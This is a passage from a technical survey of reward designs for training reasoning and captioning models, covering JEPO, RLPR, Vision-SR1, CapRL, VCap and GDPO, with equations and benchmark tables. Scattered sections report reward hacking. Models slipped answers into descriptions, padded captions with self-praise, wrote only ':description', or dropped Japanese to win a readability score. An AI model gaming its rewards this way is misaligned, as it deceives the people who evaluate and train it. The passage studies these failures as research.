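The bound is $-0.95$ for $n=2$ and approaches $-0.69$ as $n$ grows. An average of several samples varies less than a single sample, so the curvature of the logarithm lowers the bound less.

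The gradient becomes noisier because one number for the whole group now multiplies the gradient of every $z_i$, and the update adds up these products instead of averaging them. To reduce the noise, Tang and colleagues subtract the same quantity computed from the other $n-1$ samples, so that the weight of $z_i$ becomes

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}p(z_j)\Big)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p(z_j)\Big).$$

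The group version also penalizes occasional bad reasoning less. If four samples have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, the single-sample update, averaged over the group, gives the last one a weight of $-2.3$. The group update gives it $-0.29$, the lowest weight possible in a group of four. In practice, Tang and colleagues divide the weights by their standard deviation and clip them to between $-1$ and 1, which reduces this difference.

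JEPO was tested on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the group version with $n=4$ matched reinforcement learning with an answer checker on test questions, and the 70-billion-parameter model did modestly better, at about 70%. On a harder set, where the checker could not handle 40% or more of the training answers, JEPO came out slightly ahead when a language model judged the answers the checker had rejected, but reinforcement learning with the checker improved slightly faster on the checker's score.

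### How strongly each reward trains the answer

The rewards also differ in how much they train the answer. In the table, each weight applies before averaging over the group.

| Method | Reward for the reasoning | Weight for raising token $t$ of $a^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | $p(z)$ | $p(z)$ |
| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t(z)$ | $c_t(z)/T$ |
| Log-probability, or JEPO with $n=1$ | $\log p(z)$ | 1 |
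| JEPO with a group | $\log$ of the group's mean $p$ | $p(z)$ divided by the group's mean $p$ |

Zhou and colleagues object to the fixed weight of 1. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, the supervised term still trains the model to write 6 after it, which weakens the connection between reasoning and answer. VeriFree gives such a case almost no weight. The objection applies fully to the single-sample version but only partly to the group version, which gives most of the weight to the reasoning that best supports the answer. However, the group's total weight stays the same even if all its reasoning is bad. Tang and colleagues found that a coefficient of at most 0.01 on the supervised term worked best on MATH, where a larger one led the model to memorize answers. For long answers they needed a coefficient of around 1.

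*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a single unlikely token can dominate a product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 barely changes the mean but makes the product five times as large. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that $a^*$ gets without reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so reasoning gets no reward when the model could answer equally well without it.

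Unlike the update in the table's second row, RLPR's original update applies the reward to the whole sampled response, including the sampled answer, and leaves out the reward's derivative. The reward depends only on the reasoning and $a^*$, so before clipping, its effect on the sampled answer's tokens averages to zero, as with the description's reward in the previous section. On average, RLPR therefore trains the reasoning and changes the answer only through the shared weights.

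Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLPR on 77,000 questions outside mathematics averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when trained with a rule-based checker and 49.4% in Yu and colleagues' own run of VeriFree. Replacing the average of the answer's token probabilities with their product lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

### Long answers

When an answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the answer becomes ten times as likely, but its probability increases by only 0.0009, while its log-probability increases by 2.3. Long answers inevitably have small probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.91, the answer's probability rises by 0.00005, the average token probability by 0.01, and the answer's log-probability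 by 1.1.

In VeriFree, tiny probabilities weaken the updates to both the reasoning and the answer, because $p(z)$ multiplies both gradients. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could enlarge the differences between samples of reasoning, but it would not restore the weight on the answer. Using the log-probability avoids both problems. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses it, to get a finer signal than a checker's pass or fail.

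### Meta's comparison of the rewards

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta compared these rewards under one set-up in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, had short answers that a program could check. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, had long answers and about 50,000 examples each. All the methods except JEPO and supervised fine-tuning used RLOO advantages. The supervised baseline learned to answer without reasoning.

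The table shows results on the short answers with groups of 32, averaged over two runs, except for the supervised baseline. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Model and data | Measure | Answer checker | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | Supervised, no reasoning |
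|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy success (%) | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy success (%) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 12.0 |
| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy success (%) | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
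| | Sampled success (%) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy success (%) | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| | Sampled success (%) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With greedy decoding, the rewards are hard to tell apart. The paper concludes that every reward based on the known answer beat the checker, but on DeepScaleR, Qwen scored slightly lower with the log-probability reward than with the checker, and two runs are too few to settle differences this small. With sampling, log-probability training is clearly worse. A plain probability reward barely distinguishes between giving a wrong answer probability 0.99 and giving it probability 1. The log-probability reward heavily penalizes the second case, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible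 answer. Greedy decoding ignores those alternatives, but sampling sometimes picks them.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with groups of four. Its success rate with greedy decoding was close to that of the simple log-probability reward, and they judged the added complexity unjustified. With sampling, however, JEPO's success rate was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is consistent with the group bound being closer to the overall probability of the correct answer.

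On the long answers, the researchers measured only how well each model predicted the reference text. Each cell below gives the perplexity, followed by the average reasoning length in tokens, including a few formatting tokens.

| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | Supervised, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62; 474 | 3.62; 470 | 3.05; 9 | 3.04; 9 | 3.04; 34 | 3.04; 5 |
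| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27; 226 | 3.27; 225 | 2.78; 10 | 2.77; 5 | 2.78; 14 | 2.77; 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85; 134 | 4.84; 59 | 2.59; 9 | 2.56; 14 | 2.57; 15 | 2.56; 5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04; 84 | 3.66; 17 | 2.46; 15 | 2.44; 17 | 2.45; 17 | 2.44; 5 |

Models rewarded with the plain probability learned nothing about proofs. At Llama's initial average per token, a 100-token proof would have a probability of around $10^{-56}$. The paper describes log-probability rewards as the only kind that works in every setting, but rewarding the average token probability gave a perplexity within 0.03 of theirs. All the rewards that worked on proofs nearly eliminated the reasoning and produced models about as good as the supervised baseline.

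### Was the reasoning useful?

For short answers, models trained with the log-probability reward solved far more problems than the supervised models, which did not reason, and also had better perplexity. Their reasoning became shorter early in training and then lengthened again.

With long answers, the reasoning became shorter during training and never recovered its length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions and found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability of the known answer, so REINFORCE initially favors shorter reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. The researchers also first trained the model to produce the reference answers after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. The reasoning then settled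 at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity still only matched the supervised baseline.

The reasoning did not help these models predict the reference text within this amount of training, but this does not show that reasoning is useless for proofs. When the network predicts a token of the reference proof, it is given all the earlier tokens, which may already reveal most of what reasoning could have contributed. Reasoning that leads to a different valid proof can even lower the score. The comparison also did not include grading proofs sampled from the models.

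Tang and colleagues, however, found that models trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training ran about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Long reasoning may need more training before it helps, though the models were also larger. Tang and colleagues measured only likelihood, so their result doesn't show that the model wrote better proofs.

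Reasoning can also shrink without log-probability rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning collapsed after about 70 training steps on tasks with subjective labels, because guessing the label earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Making the models keep reasoning helped Mistral-7B but had mixed results for Qwen2.5, so a collapse during training does not prove that reasoning could not help. In 2023, Phan and colleagues saw reasoning shrink to nothing in an alternative to TRICE whose sampling weights happened to favor short texts. When they tuned that method to prevent the collapse, the model that proposed reasoning learned to add the correct answer at the end, whether or not the reasoning supported it.

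### Giving hard tokens more weight

A reward that averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens can favor no reasoning over reasoning that makes the full answer more likely. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and without reasoning nine of them have a probability of 0.98 and one has 0.10. Suppose some reasoning then raises the 0.10 token to 0.50 but lowers each of the others to 0.93. The probability of the full answer rises from 0.08 to 0.26, but the average token probability falls from 0.892 to 0.887.

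Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, weight each token by how hard it is to predict without reasoning. In the version that worked best on the Llama models, the weight is the negative logarithm of the token's probability after an empty $z$. In the example, the hard token has a weight of 2.30 and each easy one 0.02, so the reasoning gains 0.92 on the hard token and loses 0.01 on the others. As in RLPR, reasoning earns a reward only if it scores higher than no reasoning.

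Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general instruction dataset and tested them on nine benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted reward averaged 54.5%, compared with 43.3% for supervised fine-tuning. Their own versions of the older rewards averaged 45.7% for VeriFree, 46.5% for single-sample JEPO and 48.8% for RLPR. These are plain averages of the nine scores; the paper's overall figures are about two points higher but rank the methods in the same order. On GSM8K, the weighted reward scored 76.0%, against 65.0% for RLPR. With Llama-3.2-3B, only the weighted reward of the four beat supervised fine-tuning.

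In these runs, RLPR's reasoning became short and repetitive, while the new rewards kept it long. Yu and colleagues had seen no such collapse in their own RLPR training, which used different data. Wang and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence here that reasoning can persist through training on general data without a checker, and can improve sampled answers as well as the likelihood of a reference text. They did not include a run with an answer checker, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance is lost by training without one. Their reward also still gives one score to the entire reasoning and doesn't address how to divide the credit among its steps.

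## Giving descriptions a reward of their own

An outcome reward improves a description only to the extent that the answer depends on it. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can often reach the answer in other ways. It can guess from the wording of the question. It can also use the image while it reasons, so it can read a bar's value off a chart even if its description left that bar out. If all descriptions lead to a correct answer equally often, the outcome reward doesn't favor any of them.

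In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 272,600 question-answer pairs, rewarding only right answers and the required format. The model learned to produce short, uninformative reasoning that was enough to answer the easy training questions. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, rose only from 61.5% to 61.8%, and its score on the more general MMBench fell from 82.1% to 78.6%.

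### Answering without the image

The usual remedy is to test the description by itself. A second model, the reader, gets the question $q$ and the description $z$ but not the image, and writes an answer $a'$. The description's reward is

$$r_z=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a'=a^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the first bar-chart table, a competent reader would answer 25 given the correct descriptions in rollouts 1, 2 and 4, and 15 given the misreading in rollout 3. Rollouts 1 and 4 would therefore earn credit for their descriptions despite their wrong answers.

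Visionary-R1 requires the model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then its answer, and the reader is the language-model part of the same network. Xia and colleagues add 0.1 times the caption reward to the rewards for the answer and the format, and GRPO gives every token the advantage computed from the total. Trained on the full training set, the model scored 69.4% on MathVista and 84.1% on MMBench. To separate the effect of the caption from that of its reward, they also trained on two smaller datasets, ChartQA for the first two columns below and A-OKVQA for the last two.

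| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| GRPO without a caption | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| GRPO with a caption | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| GRPO with a caption and a caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Requiring a caption added 2.7 to 6.2 points, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5. The results in the last row also depend on a KL penalty that starts high and shrinks during training. With a fixed coefficient of 0.04, the outputs grew very long and then collapsed, and the final scores (60.9% on MathVista and 19.3% on MathVision) were lower than those in the third row.

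### A separate reader and many questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model only to write captions, so the caption doesn't share credit with any other text. The captioner sees the image and a general instruction but none of the questions. A separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers multiple-choice questions from the caption, and the captioner's reward is that model's average accuracy over several draws.

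The questions must be chosen carefully, because if the reader can guess the answer, every caption earns the same reward. A larger model wrote five questions for each image. Xing and colleagues kept those that a vision-language model could usually answer with the image but not without it, which left about 75,000 images. In a test on 20,000 examples, training on the rejected questions gave an average score 1.1 points lower. They also shuffled the answer options at every draw, since the reader tends to pick options in certain positions. Increasing the draws from one to four raised the average score on five benchmarks from 47.3% to 48.4%, and eight draws brought no further gain. Using one question per image worked almost as well as using three (48.0% versus 48.5%).

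Xing and colleagues then compared captioners by how well a text-only model could answer benchmark questions from their captions. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 39.9% to 48.3%, level with a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family. This evaluation closely resembles the training reward, so some of the gain may be specific to this kind of test. Training other vision-language models on the captions provides better evidence. Replacing the captions in two existing datasets, while keeping the images, raised these models' average scores on 12 benchmarks from 56.7% to 58.7% and from 57.1% to 59.9%. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the reward to video.

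### Two passes and two advantages

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, return to a model that both describes the image and answers the question, but they keep the two rewards apart. Each training step has two passes through the same model:

1. The model gets the image and the question and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. A right answer earns $r_a=1$.
2. The model gets the question and the description from the first pass, without the image, and writes new reasoning and a new answer. If this answer is right, $r_z=1$.

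Both rewards also include a small bonus for following the format. Li and colleagues apply GRPO's normalization to each reward separately, giving an answer advantage $A_a$ and a visual advantage $A_z$. They compute a separate policy-gradient loss and KL penalty for each pass, then add them, weighting the two policy losses equally.

The rule of Schulman and colleagues, under which each random step trains on the rewards it influences, shows what the update should look like. Let $a$ stand for the reasoning and answer in the first pass and $a'$ for those in the second. The description influences both rewards, $a$ influences only $r_a$, and $a'$ influences only $r_z$. The gradient of the expected total $r_a+r_z$ is therefore

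$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a+r_z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+r_a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)+r_z\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid q,z)\right].$$

The third term exists because the model being trained is also the reader. It trains the model to reason better from a description, while the $r_z$ in the first term trains it to write better descriptions.

The published loss appears to omit that part of the first term. It multiplies $A_a$ by the log-probabilities of the first-pass tokens and $A_z$ by those of the tokens the paper defines as second-pass actions. The description is part of the prompt in the second pass, so its tokens contribute no gradient there. Read literally, the loss trains the description on the answer reward alone, and the visual reward affects the description only through the shared weights.

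The paper's wording supports both readings. One sentence assigns the answer advantage to "all caption tokens" and the visual advantage to "all answer tokens", which fits the literal reading. Elsewhere Li and colleagues write that each reward has a clear gradient path to its own component, which would require applying $A_z$ to the description. The released code may also differ from the formula. The table shows which reward trains which text in each method, leaving out format rewards, baselines and normalization.

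| Method | Description | Reasoning and answer | Reader's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, with the model as its own reader | $r_a+r_z$ | $r_a$ | $r_z$ |
| Xia and colleagues | $r_a+0.1\,r_z$ | $r_a+0.1\,r_z$ | Not trained |
| Xing and colleagues | $r_z$ | None written | Not trained |
| Li and colleagues, as published | $r_a$ | $r_a$ | $r_z$ |

### Did Vision-SR1 improve the descriptions?

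Li and colleagues trained three models for 200 steps on about 47,000 examples from 24 existing datasets. The second pass needs no extra GPUs but makes training slower. In their example, 20 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took about 13 hours instead of 10.5, or 24% longer, although the paper also gives the overhead as 10–15%. The next table gives average scores over seven benchmarks. The second column shows results from training with an answer reward without asking for a description, and the third shows results from asking for a description but not rewarding it separately.

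| Base model | Before training | Answer reward only | Unrewarded description | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | – | 49.5 |

The full method is best in every row, by a modest margin. Asking for a description made little difference by itself, unlike in Visionary-R1. More than half of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's improvement over the unrewarded description comes from VisNumBench, a test of visual number sense, where the score rose from 35.7% to 43.5%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 0.8 points, and the full method did worse on one of them, MMMU-Pro.

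This comparison removes the visual reward, the second-pass training and the separate losses at once, so it can't show that separating the advantages helped. Some of the benefit may come from practice at reasoning without images. On MATH-500, a set of text-only mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.4% before training, 68.2% after training on the answer reward alone and 70.8% with Vision-SR1. Li and colleagues suggest that the second pass implicitly rewards text-only reasoning, which the third term of the gradient would also do.

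The paper's language shortcut rate measures the descriptions more directly. It is the share of all test questions that the model answers correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cannot reach the right answer from its description. The paper reports that the visual reward lowered the average rate from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger one. These averages don't match the paper's figures for the seven benchmarks, whose unweighted mean falls from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and stays at 8.7% for the larger one. A more accurate model has more right answers that can count as shortcuts, so the rate slightly understates any improvement. Even so, there is little sign that the larger model's descriptions became more useful, which is what one would expect if the visual advantage never trained them directly. *PDCR* (2026) uses the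 same training data but gives visual and textual reasoning steps separate advantages within a single response.

### Answers in the description and weak readers

The easiest way for the model to get full reward from the reader is to put the answer in the description, as in "Sales rose by 25." $r_z$ then repeats $r_a$ instead of measuring how well the model read the chart. Xia and colleagues therefore instruct their reader to return "Hacking Sample" instead of an answer if the description contains reasoning or conclusions. The model still moved a short chain of reasoning into the description and left the reasoning section empty when the KL coefficient was fixed at a small value of 0.008. The shrinking KL penalty reduced this problem.

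*Seeing with You* (2026) uses another language model to check whether the description contains the answer, and sets the reward to zero if it does. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) and CapRL instead hide the question from the model that describes the image. This removes the incentive to put the answer in the description, but the description must then cover anything a question might be about, and the describer must run separately from the model that answers.

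A weak reader causes the opposite error by failing on a good description. Suppose a strong reader answers correctly 95% of the time from an accurate description of the chart and 5% of the time from a misreading, and a weak reader does so 50% and 5% of the time. The weak reader halves the average difference in reward between the two descriptions. Its reward for the accurate description is also noisier, with a variance of 0.25 instead of about 0.05. Averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.06 but would not increase the difference in average reward. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that Vision-SR1 takes only one answer per description. Because Vision-SR1's reader is the model being trained, the same description can also earn a different reward later in training.

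*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses a stronger text-only reader, such as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the assumption that most visual questions need only fairly simple reasoning once the visual facts are known. The paper acknowledges that even this reader makes mistakes. The method also penalizes descriptions that exceed a length limit, for example 800 tokens.

### Comparing the description with the image

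A description can be sufficient to answer one question and still be wrong. The earlier misreading of the last two bars as 40 and 65 still leads any competent reader to the correct answer, 25. False details unrelated to the question also don't lower the reward, unless they confuse the reader. Asking several questions about each image, as CapRL can, catches more of these errors, but only those relevant to at least one question.

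Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, reward descriptions without using a reader. One reward is the description's similarity to the image, as scored by FG-CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The other is the fraction of reference keywords that the description contains. These keywords come from a stronger model's descriptions, with some manual checking. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) traces both ideas to earlier work on captioning.

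These rewards don't depend on a reader's ability to reason, but they can miss errors. If the keywords for the chart were "third quarter", "fourth quarter", "35" and "60", a description that swapped the two bars would match all four. A keyword reward also doesn't penalize additional false statements, and a single similarity score for the whole image may hardly change when a description misreads one bar. Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote excessively long outputs to get more reward. A length penalty cut the average output from 486 to 359 tokens and raised the MathVista score after this stage from 69.1% to 71.4%. The score before this stage was 69.8%, so it fell when the penalty wasn't used.

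Chen and colleagues train descriptions in a separate stage, using questions that the model already answered correctly in all eight trial rollouts. These questions would provide no training signal under an outcome reward, but they do under the description rewards. A second stage rewards answers on questions of medium difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% on MathVista after the two stages in sequence, compared with 73.9% after training on answers alone and 72.7% after training with both kinds of reward in one stage. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score of the one-stage version to interference between the two goals. The comparison covers one benchmark and doesn't test whether separate advantages for descriptions and answers would have prevented the lower score.

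Another option is to let a model that sees the image grade the description. Xing and colleagues tried two such judges, and both failed. One gave higher grades to short captions, and the captioner ended up writing only ":description". The other gave higher grades to long ones, and the captioner padded its text with irrelevant material and assurances that the caption was high quality.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more specific task. The judge compares the caption with a reference caption, lists omissions and contradictions, and checks each against the image, which overrides the reference if they disagree. It then scores correctness, completeness and writing quality separately, lowering the writing score if the caption praises itself. On 500 images, the resulting reward agreed with human rankings in 61.1% of pairwise comparisons. Chance would give 50%, so the reward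 is still a rough measure.

Their results show that captions can be equally useful for answering questions but differ widely in accuracy. When a text-only model answered questions from the captions, CapRL and VCap were nearly tied across four benchmarks, at 66.56% and 66.58%. On a test of whether the statements in a caption are true, CapRL scored 63.76% and VCap 86.42%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Lu and colleagues started from, scored 76.25% before any caption training. CapRL started from an older and smaller model, so these figures don't show that its reward made captions less accurate. Removing one part of the VCap reward at a time gives more controlled evidence. Without the correctness score, factuality in the first version of the model fell from 81.48% to 76.03%, which erased the gain from training, while coverage hardly changed. *CCCaption* (2026) also combines rewards for completeness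 and correctness, because earlier reinforcement learning for captions had led to verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations.

### Rebuilding a network's internal activity from text

The same kind of test works when the thing to describe is not an image. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's internal activity. The input is an activation vector $h$, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at one token. The describer turns $h$ into a text $z$, and a second model, the rebuilder, tries to recover $h$ from that text alone. There is no question from which to guess, and success is a matter of degree:

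$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-g_\psi(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $g_\psi(z)$ is the rebuilder's output and $\psi$ its parameters.

The describer and the rebuilder learn from the same error in different ways. The describer samples discrete tokens, so it needs reinforcement learning. For the open models in the study, it writes a group of descriptions of each vector, and GRPO makes those that lead to smaller errors more likely. The rebuilder's output is a differentiable function of $\psi$, so it can learn by ordinary supervised regression to predict the original vector from the sampled text. Both models are updated on the same batch, but the describer's update treats the rebuilder as a fixed scorer, and the rebuilder's gradient does not pass back into the describer.

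This reward doesn't require readable text, and a private code would score just as well if the rebuilder could decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text that produced each vector. This step alone lets the rebuilder recover about 30–40% of the variance in the vectors, and joint training raises that to 60–80%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a KL penalty keeps the describer close to its initial style, with the describer after the first step as the reference model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated this training on Qwen3-8B, with groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of GRPO.

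These descriptions can also be useful without being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the theme right and the details wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. The reward penalizes such an error only if it makes the rebuilt vector worse.

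## Adding several rewards into one training signal

Developers often want several things from one response, such as a caption that is both accurate and readable, or an answer that is correct, short and in the right format. The usual approach is to score each quality separately, add the scores with fixed weights, and compute one advantage for the whole response from the total:

$$R=\sum_{k}w_k r_k.$$

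### What the weights control

The weights set an exchange rate between the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a response within a length limit earns $w$. On some question, the model succeeds with probability $p_s$ if it keeps to the limit and $p_l$ if it writes more. The longer response has the higher expected total only if

$$p_l-p_s>w.$$

With $w=1$ this can never happen. With $w=0.5$ it happens only if the extra length adds more than 50 percentage points to the success rate, and with $w=0.25$ only if it adds more than 25. Lowering $w$ therefore changes the best behavior on few questions until $w$ is quite small.

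Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, saw this pattern when training a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses to AIME problems by at most 0.4 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. They attribute this to the rewards' difference in difficulty, because the model tends to maximize the easier one first, whatever the weights. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while the correctness score fell. Both explanations may be right, since the inequality concerns where training ends up and the difficulty affects what the model learns first.

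A reward's influence on the update also depends on how much it varies. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the group is large and the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For example, if a model answers correctly 5% of the time and meets the length limit half the time, and the two rewards have equal weights, the correlation is 0.40 for correctness and 0.92 for length.

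Ichihara and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability, compared with 0.40 for a real translation. To prevent this, they normalized each reward within the group before adding them. With this change, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after GRPO.

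### GDPO: normalizing each reward first

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, uses the same idea. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole training batch. Each group's advantages already add up to zero, so this step only divides them by one shared number, which keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

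The paper's main example has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1). If the second earns both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. GDPO gives the same advantages for (0, 1), because the reward that neither rollout earned contributes zero. For (0, 2), each reward contributes ±0.7071, so the advantages are −1.4142 and +1.4142.

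Another of the paper's examples is mistaken. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three rollouts with $r_1=(1,1,0)$ and $r_2=(0,0,1)$, which all have a total reward of 1. Since $r_2 = 1 - r_1$, the two normalized rewards are opposites and sum to zero for every rollout.

In larger groups, GDPO does distinguish between responses with the same total reward, based on how rare each success or failure is. The next table shows two groups of eight rollouts, with equal weights and before the batch step. Both groups have four responses that are short but wrong and one that is right but long. The other three are neither short nor right in the first group, and both short and right in the second.

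| Group | Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer in eight | Right but long | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| | Short but wrong | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| One long response in eight | Right but long | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| | Short but wrong | 1 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

In the first group, GDPO favors the rare right answer, as a developer would probably want. In the second, it penalizes the one long response more than any of the wrong ones. GDPO therefore no longer optimizes the developer's weighted sum. Bay and Yearick's result for GRPO with a single reward of 0 or 1 applies to each reward separately, so in large groups GDPO increases $\sum_k 2w_k\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$ on each question instead of $\sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the rate at which the model earns reward $k$.

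### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and each figure is an average over five runs with four rollouts per question.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
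| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 17.9 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format (%) | 4.7 | 76.3 | 0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy (%) | 31.9 | 39.2 | – | 40.9 |
| | Correct format (%) | 58.4 | 81.6 | – | 82.2 |

Without division by the standard deviation, (0, 1) and (0, 2) also get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, yet the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. The failure could instead come from the difference in reward scales. Correctness spans six units and format only one, so groups that differ only in format produce small updates unless they are enlarged, as they are by the division in both GRPO and GDPO. A run with both rewards on the same scale would have distinguished between these explanations.

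For mathematics, one reward was 1 for a correct answer and the other was 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens; each was otherwise 0. Each cell below shows accuracy on AIME, then the share of responses over the limit, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8; 91.5 | 23.1; 10.8 | 29.4; 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4; 85.6 | 50.2; 2.1 | 53.1; 0.2 |
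| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7; 71.3 | 54.6; 2.5 | 56.9; 0.1 |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses short. With the smallest model, it did better than GRPO on all four of the other mathematics benchmarks. With the two larger models, the differences on those benchmarks were under one point, some favoring GDPO and others GRPO.

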